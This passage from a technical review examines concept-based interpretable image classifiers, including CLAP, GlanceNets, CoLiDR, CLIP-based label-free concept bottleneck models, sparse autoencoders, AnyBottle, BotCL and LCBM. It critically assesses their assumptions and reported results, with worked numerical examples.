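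The bird result is a poor test of learning from few labels. If all images of a species share the same concept labels, one labelled image per species gives the labels for all the others, since their species is known. Hu and colleagues appear to have used shared labels, given the high concept accuracies. The skin lesions are a better test because two lesions with the same diagnosis can have different concept labels.

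High class accuracy also doesn't reliably show that a model had enough concept labels. Hu and colleagues tested their method on images of five types of white blood cell, with concept labels on one image per type. When they left out the provisional labels based on image locations, the model got only 57.8% of the concepts right but still identified the cell type 99.5% of the time.

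## Variational autoencoders built to classify

The simplest way to classify images with a VAE is to train it on unlabelled images and then fit a linear classifier to the encoder's means. The latent variables may then lack a property that decides the class but changes few pixels, such as the shape of a beak's tip, and a single variable may mix several properties. Training the VAE and the classifier together helps the latent variables capture the missing properties but does not separate the mixed ones.

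### Accurate predictions from mixed features

Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, analyse this joint version. They divide the latent variables into core variables, z_core, which f uses to predict the class, and style variables, z_style, which only the decoder uses. Training maximises

L_p = E_q[ln p(x|z) + ln p(y|z_core)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

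which is the ELBO plus the log-probability that f gives to the correct class.

The extra class term makes small but informative details worth storing. Suppose that storing the shape of the beak's tip raises the probability of the correct species from 0.5 to 0.95. The class term improves by 0.64 nats, only slightly more than the decoder gains by raising its probability for one white pixel from 0.5 to 0.9. Researchers can multiply the class term by a weight to give such details more influence. With a weight of 200, which Taeb and colleagues used for chest x-rays, the same improvement becomes 128 nats, equal to the gain from 218 such pixels.

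However, the class term does not favour separate features over mixed ones. Take again an object's size s and position p, and their mixtures a = (s + p)/√2 and b = (s − p)/√2. If the class depends only on size, a classifier that receives s and p can use the score 2s. A classifier that receives a and b can compute the same score as √2·a + √2·b = (s + p) + (s − p) = 2s, so the two have identical class losses. But the second classifier gives equal weight to two features that each change both the object's size and its position. Its weights therefore make position appear to matter, although position's two contributions to the score always cancel.

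Taeb and colleagues prove that maximising L_p gives the best possible predictions under suitable assumptions, but note that the core variables can still be arbitrary linear mixtures of the true ones. Their model trained on MPI3D with L_p alone predicted the class labels fully, but several factors changed together within a single latent traversal.

### Two encoders and one decoder

Taeb and colleagues developed CLAP (concept learning and prediction) to separate the features using only images and class labels. CLAP assumes that core and style properties together determine each image. In a chest x-ray, disease changes core properties, such as the shape of the heart or the lungs. Style properties, such as the patient's build or the scanner, vary independently of the disease. CLAP also assumes that, among patients with the same disease labels, the core properties are independent Gaussians whose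 means and variances depend on those labels.

CLAP adds a second encoder, r, which receives the class label y along with the image. Its objective is

L_cl = E_r[ln p(x|z)] − KL(r(z|x, y) ‖ p(z|y))

The prior p(z|y) has a learned mean and variance for each core variable in each class, and is a standard Gaussian for the style variables. As in Khemakhem and colleagues' iVAE, a prior that depends on the class can rule out mixed variables if the classes differ enough. The encoder r needs the class label as input, so it cannot help to predict that label, and CLAP uses it only during training.

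The two encoders share one decoder. If the decoder turns every code into a different image, both encoders must return the same code for an image so that the decoder can rebuild it exactly. The encoder that works without labels therefore learns the same separate variables as r. To classify a new image, CLAP uses this encoder and f.

The full objective is to maximise

L_p + L_cl − λρ

where ρ penalises unnecessary latent variables and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Let dᵢ be the list of weights that connect core variable i to the decoder and wᵢ the list that connects it to f. In the experiments,

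ρ = Σᵢ √(‖dᵢ‖² + ‖wᵢ‖²)

Suppose one variable serves both the decoder and the classifier, with weights of length 3 and 4. The penalty is √(9 + 16), or 5. If separate variables serve them with the same weights, the penalty is 3 + 4, or 7. Training therefore favours variables that serve both. When Taeb and colleagues removed the penalty, the model used some variables to rebuild the image and others for prediction. Nobody can name the prediction variables from a traversal, because changing them barely changes the image.

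### What the guarantee assumes

Taeb and colleagues prove that CLAP recovers the true core variables, up to their order and scale, and predicts the class as well as the image allows. The model may have more latent variables than there are true properties, because ρ removes the surplus. The main conditions are as follows:

- The data are unlimited, the images contain no noise, and training finds the best possible solution.
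- Different codes always produce different images.
- f is flexible enough to represent the best classifier based on the core variables.
- For some pair of label values, every core property has a different variance under the two, and no two properties' variances change by the same factor.

As with the iVAE, the variances matter because a change in them can make mixtures such as a and b dependent within a class, a dependence the prior cannot represent. But if a disease doubled the variance of both heart size and lung size, their mixtures would still fit the prior as well as the true variables do. If the disease left the variance of heart size unchanged, the proof would not guarantee that the model separates heart size from the style variables.

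Two suitable label values are enough for any number of core variables, whereas Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem requires at least 21 for ten Gaussian variables. A weaker version of the variance condition lets different properties change between different pairs of label values. But a change in the average alone is not enough here either. The guarantee would therefore not cover a disease that enlarged every heart by the same amount, although an enlarged heart is the kind of concept a doctor would want the model to find.

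The division into core and style is also purely statistical. If the sickest patients go to a hospital with an unusual scanner, the scanner's effect on the image depends on the disease and no longer meets the definition of style. CLAP could then present that effect as a core feature. The theorem does not rule this out, though a person might notice it in a traversal.

### Synthetic objects and chest x-rays

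Taeb and colleagues tested CLAP on MPI3D, 3D Shapes and SmallNORB. They defined yes-or-no class labels using a few of the known factors. For example, one of the four MPI3D labels is "yes" if the object is small and has one of four colours and one of four shapes. Every model had 10 core and 20 style variables, more than it needed.

CLAP's accuracy was above 99% on all three datasets. On MPI3D, always giving the more common answer would be right an average of 67% of the time across the four labels, so the model had clearly learned the task. In the traversals, separate variables changed the object's size, shape and colour, and f gave the surplus variables negligible weight. Taeb and colleagues judged the traversals by eye, although the known factors would have allowed a score such as DCI. They also chose the class weight and λ for each dataset by looking at traversals of training images. This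 favours settings that happen to give clear pictures, although it uses no test data.

The made-up labels do not fit the theorem's assumptions. If the MPI3D label described above is "no" for a small white object, the object cannot be a cone, because white and cone are both on the "yes" lists, so size, colour and shape are not independent among the "no" images. CLAP's results on these labels suggest that it can work outside its guarantee, but they do not test the guarantee.

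When Taeb and colleagues trained CLAP with that label alone, it recovered the concepts less well. In theory, one yes-or-no label can be enough for any number of core variables, so either the violated assumptions or the limits of real training could explain the result. In practice, CLAP therefore does best on images that already have several different class labels.

Two earlier models served as comparisons. The first, a self-explaining neural network (SENN), learns features with an autoencoder and computes a new set of linear weights for each image. It illustrates each feature with the training images that best represent it. On MPI3D, the images chosen for one feature differed in colour, shape and camera angle, so a person would struggle to name the feature. This agrees with Koh and colleagues' finding that a SENN encoded the knee concepts little better than a standard network. The second,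 CCVAE, is a 2021 VAE that learns from images and their labels. On 3D Shapes, its variables did not match the true factors. Taeb and colleagues made both judgements from pictures too.

The chest x-rays are a more realistic test. Each image has 14 yes-or-no disease labels and no concept labels. CLAP's accuracy was 90.3% and CCVAE's was 89.8%, a difference that is weak evidence that CLAP is better. Taeb and colleagues do not compare either figure with the accuracy of always predicting "no disease", which would be more accurate than CLAP if the average disease appeared in fewer than 9.7% of the images. Accuracy alone therefore does not show that either model can detect disease. One would also need to know how many of the sick patients each model identified and how many healthy ones it wrongly flagged.

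Taeb and colleagues named the x-ray features by looking at the traversals. They labelled two of CLAP's variables "heart shape" and "lung shape", whereas the heart and lungs changed together in CCVAE's traversals. They describe the changes as very nuanced and highlight them in the images. They did not test whether radiologists working independently would choose the same names.

They also present the weights of f as medically sensible, because "lung shape" had more influence on the prediction of infiltration, in which dense substances appear in the lungs, than on that of atelectasis. But atelectasis is a collapse of part of the lung, so one could just as well have expected the opposite. A plausible reason for a weight is easy to find after seeing it, so such agreement is weak evidence that "lung shape" is the right name.

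### Alignment as a definition of interpretability

With CLAP, people name the features after training. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, use concept labels to fix the names beforehand, as in a CBM, but keep the decoder and the KL penalty of a VAE. They first define what makes a feature interpretable. They assume that people understand some of the generative factors behind an image, such as hair colour or the size of an object. A set of latent variables is aligned with these factors if it meets two conditions:

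- **Disentanglement:** each factor has its own latent variable, and fixing the factor fixes that variable, whatever the other factors do.
- **Monotonicity:** as the factor increases, its latent variable either always increases or always decreases.

Disentanglement alone would allow some features that are hard to interpret. Suppose size runs from 1 to 5 and a latent variable equals (size − 3)². The variable depends only on size, but a value of 4 can mean either the smallest object or the largest. A linear classifier, which gives the variable a single weight, could not tell the two apart. Requiring the variable to be monotonic in size rules this out. However, alignment allows more than one variable per factor, so two variables can both follow size.

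Marconato and colleagues describe the definition as conservative, because people can also interpret some variables that mix factors. For instance, rotating the axes of a map gives another usable set of coordinates. The definition also covers only the relation between variables and factors. It assumes that a particular person understands each factor, which an alignment score cannot measure.

To measure alignment, they use DCI's disentanglement score with a linear regression. This captures monotonicity only indirectly, since a linear regression may fit a curved but order-preserving relation less well than a straight one. They therefore also report the regression's accuracy, calculated as 1 minus 6 times its mean squared error. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, random guesses have an average squared error of 1/6 and so score zero.

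### GlanceNets compared with CBMs

A GlanceNet divides its latent variables into concepts, z_concept, which f uses, and other variables that serve only to rebuild the image. Its loss is

−E_q[ln p(x|z) + ln p(y|z_concept)] + β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|y)) + γ L_C

The concept loss L_C, which Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues used to train VAEs with few labels, applies only to images with concept labels. For each class, the prior p(z|y) is a Gaussian whose mean serves as the class's prototype, or typical code. Unlike CLAP, a GlanceNet has only one encoder, which does not receive the class label.

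Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with CBMs on dSprites, MPI3D and CelebA. They gave both kinds of model the same encoder and number of latent variables, and trained them on the concepts and the class jointly. For CelebA, they used the ten attributes that CBMs could predict well. They generated the class labels with a random linear rule for dSprites and by automatically grouping similar factor values for the other two datasets. They varied the share of training images with concept labels from 1% to 100%, which gave five comparisons per dataset.

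GlanceNets were better aligned than the CBMs in 13 of the 15 comparisons and about as accurate at predicting the class in 14. Their alignment was up to 15 points higher on dSprites and at least 8 points higher on MPI3D. On CelebA, where the figures are averages over seven training runs, it was almost 8 points higher with all the concept labels. With labels on 10% of the images, GlanceNets scored slightly lower than the CBMs, and with labels on 1%, neither model aligned well.

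On CelebA, the two models predicted the concepts about equally well, so concept accuracy did not reveal the difference in alignment, just as it does not reveal leakage. Marconato and colleagues did not test whether people found the better-aligned features easier to understand, or whether correcting those features improved the predictions more.

The comparison also does not show which part of a GlanceNet helps, because the CBM lacks the decoder, the random draws from the encoder and the class-dependent prior. A strong KL penalty does not seem to be the reason, since alignment was best with β near 1, its value in a plain VAE. Marconato and colleagues attribute this result to the concept labels, which β-VAEs do not have.

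On CelebA, alignment rose when the models had 20 or 40 latent variables instead of 10, with the same ten concepts labelled and the extra variables left for properties outside the concept list. Alignment was highest in a version with 40 variables and a penalty on total correlation. But Marconato and colleagues left hats and baldness out of that model's traversals because the decoder could not draw them properly, so a person who relied on the traversals could not have checked those two labelled concepts.

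### Rejecting unfamiliar images

GlanceNets also include a test for images unlike those used in training. After training, the program measures how far the codes of each class lie from the class's prototype and how large the reconstruction errors are, then sets each threshold to include 95% of the training images. A GlanceNet rejects a new image if its reconstruction error is too large or its code is too far from every prototype. Up to 10% of the training images can fail at least one check, so the model may also reject some ordinary images.

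Marconato and colleagues present this as a remedy for leakage, which they describe as a difference between training and test images. In their account, some factors vary during training while others stay fixed, and the concept scores turn out to carry information about the fixed factors when those vary in the test images.

They tested the idea with a version of Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment. The models learned the concepts "four" and "five" from images of those two digits only. A linear classifier then had to use the two concept scores to predict whether other digits were odd or even. In a similar test on dSprites, the models learned shape, size and rotation from objects near the centre of the image, and the classifier then had to predict a label that depended on position. In both tests, leakage is twice the difference between the classifier's accuracy and 50%, so a leakage of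 28% means an accuracy of 64%. When a GlanceNet rejected an image, the program gave it a random class label.

| Model | Leakage on digits | Leakage on dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet with rejection | about 2% | negligible |

Without rejection, GlanceNets leaked at least as much as CBMs, so the whole improvement came from rejection rather than better alignment. Marconato and colleagues also conclude from the digit results that alignment and disentanglement alone are not enough to prevent leakage.

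The concept scores of the rejected images still contain the extra information, but the program does not use it. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the digits. Giving random labels to 85% of the images would by itself cut a leakage of 30% to 4.5%, so most of the improvement comes from how the test treats rejected images. Refusing to classify an unfamiliar image can still be the right decision, for example when a model trained on adult x-rays is given a child's.

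Rejection also cannot prevent leakage on images like those in the training data. In the earlier example, the "hooked beak" score revealed whether a bird was an albatross or a cormorant. A GlanceNet trained on both species would have no basis for rejecting either bird. Its prior could even encourage this leakage, because the mean for "hooked beak" can differ between classes. The same limit applies to Margeloiu and colleagues' one-concept knee models.

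### Building one concept from several latent variables

In a GlanceNet, each concept is a latent variable. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) object in *CoLiDR* that the concepts people use are often not the factors that produce an image. "Black hair" and "wavy hair" both depend on whatever makes something look like hair, and blackness can also be part of "black beard". A model that gives every concept its own independent variable cannot represent what the concepts share.

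CoLiDR therefore puts another layer between the latent variables and the concepts:

1. A VAE encodes the image as 64 latent variables for simple images or 512 for photographs.
2. A separate small network transforms each latent variable.
3. Each concept is a weighted sum of the transformed variables, and concept labels train the sums that have names.
4. A linear f predicts the class from the named concepts alone.

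A second set of networks rebuilds the latent variables from the concepts, and the loss penalises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt variables. CoLiDR also has unnamed concepts, because a few named ones could not hold enough information to rebuild the variables. For CelebA, 20 of the 512 concepts have names.

Sinha and colleagues compared CoLiDR with a CBM and with a GlanceNet that had no rejection step. The table's last column shows results for a newer version of the Animals with Attributes photographs.

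| Class accuracy | dSprites | 3D Shapes | CelebA | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 92.4% | 91.3% | 82.8% | 53.1% |
| GlanceNet | 93.1% | 91.5% | 81.4% | 51.7% |
| CoLiDR | 92.9% | 91.6% | 82.8% | 52.1% |

Sinha and colleagues report that CoLiDR's variants outperform the CBM on three of the four datasets, but the reported figures for CelebA are equal. The other differences are under one percentage point, which is too small to rank the methods without results from repeated training runs. Concept errors were also nearly identical, except on the animal images, where the CBM got 33% of the concepts wrong, CoLiDR 36% and the GlanceNet 44%.

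The main argument for CoLiDR is that it explains each concept in terms of simpler factors, but this requires the latent variables to be disentangled. Sinha and colleagues assume that they are and report no disentanglement score. They set β to 0.025 for the synthetic images, 0.000025 for CelebA and 0.00001 for the animals. The strength of the penalty depends on whether the code sums or averages the reconstruction error over the pixels, but for the photographs it is weaker than in a plain VAE either way. The impossibility theorem also applies, because no labels refer to individual latent variables.

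As evidence that CoLiDR's concepts depend on the right parts of the image, Sinha and colleagues compared its saliency maps with those of a separate network trained to recognise the concepts. They measured overlap as the area the two maps shared divided by the total area they covered. For the two latent variables that contributed most to each CelebA concept, the overlap averaged 0.63, against 0.24 for the CBM. Such maps are weak evidence of what a feature means, for the reasons discussed with Margeloiu and colleagues' bird models. Even if the maps are right, a person who wants to know what makes up "wavy hair" gets a weighted sum of up to 512 unnamed variables.

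### A Gaussian for each word

*The Conceptual VAE* (Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues, 2022) connects each latent variable directly to a group of words. One variable stands for colour, one for size, one for shape and one for vertical position. Each word, such as "red" or "small", has its own Gaussian on the matching variable, with a learned mean and variance. During training, the KL penalty pulls the code of a red object towards the Gaussian for "red" instead of towards the standard Gaussian.

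The model names the colour of a new object by comparing the encoder's Gaussian with the Gaussian of each colour word and choosing the word with the smallest KL divergence. For two Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the divergence is

KL = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)/(2σ₂²) − ½

In one trained model, "red" had a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.17, and "green" had a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.12. If the encoder gives an object a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.15 on the colour variable, the divergence is about 0.3 from "red" and 23 from "green", so the model classifies the object as red.

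Shaikh and colleagues trained the model on computer-generated shapes, with three words for each property. They also tested versions trained on images that each had labels for only one or two of the four properties, chosen at random. For an unlabelled property, the model used an equal mixture of the Gaussians for its three words.

| Labels per image | Training images | Colour | Size | Shape | Position |
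|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| four | 3,000 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| two | 6,000 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| one | 12,000 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 92% |

The model can therefore learn from images with only partial descriptions, such as most captions. Each training set still contained 12,000 labels, so the model did not need fewer labels overall. The images were also very simple, and Shaikh and colleagues note that the task should be trivial for an ordinary image network.

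In a separate test with seven colour words, the model arranged the colours as blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow and green, which is their order around a colour wheel. The labels gave no information about this order. It plausibly arose because neighbouring hues look alike, and a VAE tends to give similar images neighbouring codes.

V-CEM and the minimal concept bottleneck model, both from 2025, use similar Gaussian targets without reconstructing the image, so they avoid the bias towards properties that change many pixels. But without a decoder, they cannot produce a latent traversal, which in the Conceptual VAE lets a person see an object's colour change step by step from blue to red.

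## Concept bottlenecks without hand-labelled images

Since 2022, researchers have built CBMs for image datasets that have class labels but no concept labels. The concepts come from a language model, from inside a trained image network, or from the classification task itself. All three approaches still depend on some human labels, and several tests suggest that the concepts often do not match their names.

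### Concepts from a language model, scores from CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a phrase into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. Training on captioned images moves each image's embedding close to that of its own caption. The embedding of "hooked beak" should therefore lie closer to pictures of hooked beaks than to other pictures. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the score of a concept as

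c = (E_text · E_img − μ) / σ

Here E_text · E_img is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities over the training images. An image with a similarity of 0.26 to "hooked beak" scores 2 if the mean is 0.22 and the standard deviation is 0.02. A score of 2 means that the image matches the phrase unusually well, but not that a beak is visible. A picture of an eagle with its head hidden might get a high score because eagles and hooked beaks appear together in captions and other text.

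The post-hoc CBM of 2022 keeps the weights of a trained image network fixed and represents each concept as a direction in the network's activations. The direction can come from CLIP's text embedding of the concept's name, or from a separate dataset such as Broden, whose images people have already labelled with concepts. The images to be classified need no concept labels in either case. An image's score for a concept measures how far its activations point in that direction, and a linear classifier f predicts the class from these scores.

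The label-free CBM of 2023 also automates the creation of the concept list. GPT-3 proposes concepts for each class name, and CLIP scores every training image on each concept. A linear layer on top of any image network then learns to reproduce CLIP's scores, and a sparse linear f, in which most weights are zero, learns to predict the classes. LaBo, from the same year, also combines a language model's proposals with CLIP. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) object in *Concepts from Representations* that such lists often contain properties no picture can show, such as the taste of a food. A 2024 method, VLG-CBM, replaces CLIP's scores with yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a network that searches an image for objects matching a phrase.

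These methods replace concept labels with other human work. People wrote the captions that trained CLIP and the text that trained the language model, chose the class names used in the prompts, and supplied the class labels that train f. Caption writers usually mention what they find notable, so CLIP's training data probably contains many more captions about eagles than about the colour of their legs.

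### Concepts found inside a trained network

A list written in advance may include concepts that the image network does not encode. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, therefore take the concepts from the network's own activations. They collect the activations for many images in a table A, with one row per image, and approximate it as

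A ≈ U Cᵀ

Each column of C is a direction in the activations, and each row of U lists how much of each direction is in one image's activations. Schrodi and colleagues allow no negative numbers in C or U, so each image's activations are a sum of parts.

Schrodi and colleagues also add a gate that sets weak concept scores to zero separately for each image. On ImageNet, their model used an average of 21 of its 3,000 concepts per image and was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the original network. A label-free CBM reached 78.1% but used 4,238 concepts per image. An explanation with 21 concepts is far easier to read, provided someone can work out what each concept represents. When they erased the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the score of the matching concept fell, which is evidence that the directions correspond to real features.

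A sparse autoencoder finds such directions with a small neural network. Its input is the list of activations, a, that a trained image network produces for an image or for one patch of it. An encoder ψ turns a into a code u, and a matrix V rebuilds a from the code:

u = ψ(a)

a ≈ V u

Training minimises the squared error ‖a − Vu‖² while keeping most entries of u at zero, for example by allowing only k of them to be non-zero. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers and the columns of V are the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) can be written as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third, so the sparse code uses only the third direction.

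A VAE compresses an image into a few latent variables, most of which it uses for every image. A sparse autoencoder usually spreads an image network's activations over thousands of entries, only a few of which are active at once. It has no random draws or KL term, and it needs no image decoder because it rebuilds activations instead of pixels. A small beak can therefore matter as much as a large sky if the image network encodes it as strongly. But without an image decoder there are no latent traversals, so people or programs usually name an entry by looking at the images that activate it most.

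Sparsity is also the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows is necessary. Rotating a code that is mostly zeros generally fills in the zeros, so the rotated code scores worse in training. Training therefore favours some directions over others, but those directions may not match any concept people have a word for.

### Naming what the autoencoder finds

The discover-then-name CBM of 2024 trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings. It compares each direction the autoencoder learns with the text embeddings of a list of words and names the direction after the closest word.

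Gong and colleagues' PCBM-ReD takes more steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder finds directions in CLIP's image embeddings.
2. A multimodal language model describes the images that activate each direction most, and a second language model turns the descriptions into candidate concepts.
3. The second model also scores the candidates, and the program drops those that are hard to see, do not help to tell classes apart or describe the background.
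4. The program picks concepts one at a time, each time adding the one whose text embedding most improves the reconstruction of the image embeddings.
5. It approximates each image's embedding as a weighted sum of a few of these text embeddings, and the weights serve as the concept scores.
6. A linear classifier predicts the class from the approximation.

Gong and colleagues compared several methods using the same CLIP network. The linear probe is a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings and uses no concepts.

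| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.8% | 70.1% | 72.1% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 84.5% | 56.0% | 63.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 86.4% | 65.1% | 62.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Discover-then-name | 87.6% | 67.5% | 68.4% |
| PCBM-ReD | 88.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |

With a larger CLIP network, PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97% accuracy over 11 image datasets, compared with 87.38% for the linear probe and 85.72% for LaBo. Accuracy depends heavily on the image network. In Schrodi and colleagues' tests, a label-free CBM identified 74.4% of the birds, 12 points more than in the table, because its image network had already been trained on those birds.

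PCBM-ReD's high accuracy follows largely from its design. The method chooses concepts that reconstruct CLIP's embedding, so a classifier using the reconstructed embedding should do about as well as one using the original, even if the concepts don't describe the image. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, the concept that contributes most to the correct label "Tibetan terrier" is "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes".

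Gong and colleagues also asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the concepts were visible, described the image and had a causal link to the class. The volunteers rated PCBM-ReD higher than a version whose concepts came from a language model that had not seen the images. These ratings show that the phrases are plausible, but not that the model's concept scores measure what the phrases describe.

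### Keeping only the concepts a task needs

A sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of candidate concepts, far more than a person can check. AnyBottle (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) picks a small set for each task before naming any concepts. It first trains an unrestricted classifier, the teacher, on the image network's embeddings. It then adds concepts one at a time to a bottleneck that learns to imitate the teacher.

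In each round, the program fits the teacher's class scores as well as it can with a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far. The part it cannot fit is the residual, R. The program takes the images with the largest residuals and looks for patches that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck. Concepts active in those patches become candidates, and each gets the score

s = ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖

where c lists the concept's activation on every image. Suppose that there are four images and one class score, with residuals of 1, 1, −1 and −1. A concept with activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 scores 2/√2, or 1.41. A concept that is equally active on all four images scores 0, because it cannot explain why the teacher treats them differently.

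Once the set is complete, the final classifier trains on random numbers of concepts, always keeping those chosen earliest. It can then stop adding concepts once its confidence is high enough. In Stammer and colleagues' examples, an image of a gorilla needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence, while one of a polar bear needed 14 to reach 95%.

Stammer and colleagues tested AnyBottle on six image collections. On five of them, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the whole autoencoder code. Across all six, it used an average of 145 concepts, and its accuracy averaged 0.4 points below the teacher's. Random selection used an average of 231 concepts and was 2.1 points below the teacher. Skin lesions were the hardest case, where the teacher was weak and AnyBottle's concept set was about half the size of the active code.

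The concepts still need to be checked, though a short list makes this feasible. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that if the teacher relies on a misleading background, AnyBottle looks for concepts that reproduce the mistake. To name the concepts, they propose an automated agent that edits images to test, for instance, whether a concept depends on colour or shape. They leave verifying those names to future work.

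AnyBottle needs no concept labels and, in principle, no network trained on captions. However, the image tests used a network based on CLIP, which is trained on captions, so captions still influenced the features. The method also uses class labels to train the teacher, to help locate the patches that influence the teacher, and to train the final classifier.

### Concepts learned together with the task

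A model can also learn the concepts and the classifier together from images and class labels. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents BotCL, which gives each concept a learned vector and compares it with the features at every location in the image. This produces an attention map of where the concept appears, which BotCL condenses into a score t between 0 and 1. A linear classifier receives only these scores. Extra loss terms push the scores towards 0 or 1 and make each concept look similar across images and different from other concepts.

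Wang and colleagues tried two additions to the classification loss to make the concepts easier to recognise. In one version, a decoder rebuilds the image from the scores, as in a VAE but without the KL term. The other version uses a contrastive loss, which compares pairs of images. It rescales each score t to 2t − 1, multiplies the two images' values concept by concept and adds up the products. The loss pushes the sigmoid of this sum towards 1 if the images share a class and towards 0 otherwise.

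For example, if two images both have the scores (1, 1, 0), their rescaled values are both (1, 1, −1). The products of the matching values sum to 3, and the sigmoid of 3 is 0.95. The loss is 0.05 if the images show the same species and 3.05 if they show different ones.

| Model | Digits | Birds | ImageNet, first 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 98.8% | 73.1% | 78.6% |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 98.3% | 69.3% | 72.0% |
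| BotCL, contrastive | 98.0% | 74.0% | 79.5% |

Reconstruction worked slightly better on the digits, where strokes appear in predictable places. For photographs, 50 scores contain too little information about where everything is to rebuild the picture. The contrastive loss avoids this problem by using the class labels again. It rewards any set of scores that identifies the class, so it does not by itself favour a score for "hooked beak" over a score for a group of species.

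Wang and colleagues asked people to choose phrases describing what each concept's attention maps highlighted. For the birds, 87% of responses named something consistent, compared with 95% for hand-marked regions and 21% for random scribbles. Two people chose the same phrase 53% of the time, close to the 60% for hand-marked regions. But a test with known shapes showed that one concept often covered several shapes. BotCL also needs the right number of concepts for each dataset, and its accuracy drops when there are more than 200 classes.

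De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, stay closer to the VAE. Their Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM) maximises

E_q[ln p(x|c) + ln p(y|c)] − KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c))

This has the same form as the joint objective that Taeb and colleagues analysed, but each concept is a binary variable (present or absent) instead of a Gaussian one. The prior gives each concept a fixed probability of being present, such as 0.2.

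Applying the KL term to each image separately would push every concept's probability towards 0.2 in every image, which would discourage confident predictions. De Santis and colleagues therefore apply it to the average probability over a batch of images. If a concept has probability 1 in one of five images and 0 in the other four, the average is 0.2 and the penalty is zero. Separate penalties would be 1.61 nats for the first image and 0.22 nats for each of the others. The batch version controls how often a concept occurs, but unlike a VAE's KL term, it does not penalize the information stored about each image.

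As in a concept embedding model, each concept also has a vector, which in LCBM contains 128 numbers. The decoder uses the vectors of the concepts that are present, and the classifier uses each concept's vector to set that concept's weights. The table compares LCBM with other models built on the same type of image network. The last column shows how well each model's concepts agree with human labels for the birds after a program pairs each concept with its best match.

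| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | Tiny ImageNet | Concept F1, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 68.0% | 82.2% | 57.6% | – |
| Label-free CBM | 58.8% | 46.0% | 43.1% | 0.45 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 51.1% | 81.7% | 33.6% | 0.37 |
| LCBM | 60.5% | 81.8% | 57.8% | 0.55 |

De Santis and colleagues state that LCBM loses no more than one or two points of accuracy, but their figures show a loss of over seven on the birds. BotCL also did far worse in their tests than in Wang and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that De Santis and colleagues used 112 concepts for the birds, and Wang and colleagues found that training tends to fail with too many. The label-free CBM's poor result on skin lesions fits the concern that CLIP and language models encode too little information about specialised images.

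In a study with 72 people, LCBM's concepts were easier to recognise than BotCL's. Participants were up to 25 points better at spotting an image that did not belong to a concept, and up to 64 points better at choosing one that did. But the vectors make the predictions harder to interpret, because the same concept can count for a class in one image and against it in another. Some of the learned concepts are backgrounds, such as "white background", which helped the model to recognise a rat.

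BotCL and LCBM both learn from class labels and start from pretrained image networks, but neither needs captions or a language model. A person still has to look at example images to name each concept, and checking whether the names fit requires human concept labels.

### Nonsense concepts with high accuracy

Tapli and colleagues tested whether label-free CBMs depend on their concepts at all. They replaced the proposed concepts with random strings of letters, such as "yeoxs", or with terms from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. The models were still more than 85% accurate on 100 ImageNet classes.

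The reason is that both steps of such a model are linear. If W_c turns the image features into concept scores and W_f turns the scores into class scores, the whole calculation is W_f W_c times the features, which is a single linear classifier. Take two features, a₁ and a₂, and two meaningless scores:

"hooked beak" = 2a₁ + a₂

"webbed feet" = a₁ − a₂

Adding the two scores and dividing by 3 gives a₁. Subtracting twice the second score from the first and dividing by 3 gives a₂. A linear f can therefore make the same predictions from the scores as from the features, whatever the scores are called.

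Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that the activations can be recovered even from fewer scores than there are features. If the activations vary in only m independent directions, m random scores are generally enough. On CIFAR-100, post-hoc, label-free and VLG-CBMs with real concept names were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random directions.

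Tapli and colleagues' remedy is a non-linear step between the image features and the concept scores, which they present as a way to force predictions through the concepts. With this step, accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes fell from about 85% with real concepts to about 60% with random strings, still far above the 1% expected from guessing. The step makes accuracy more sensitive to the choice of concepts, but accuracy is still not a reliable test of whether the concepts are meaningful.

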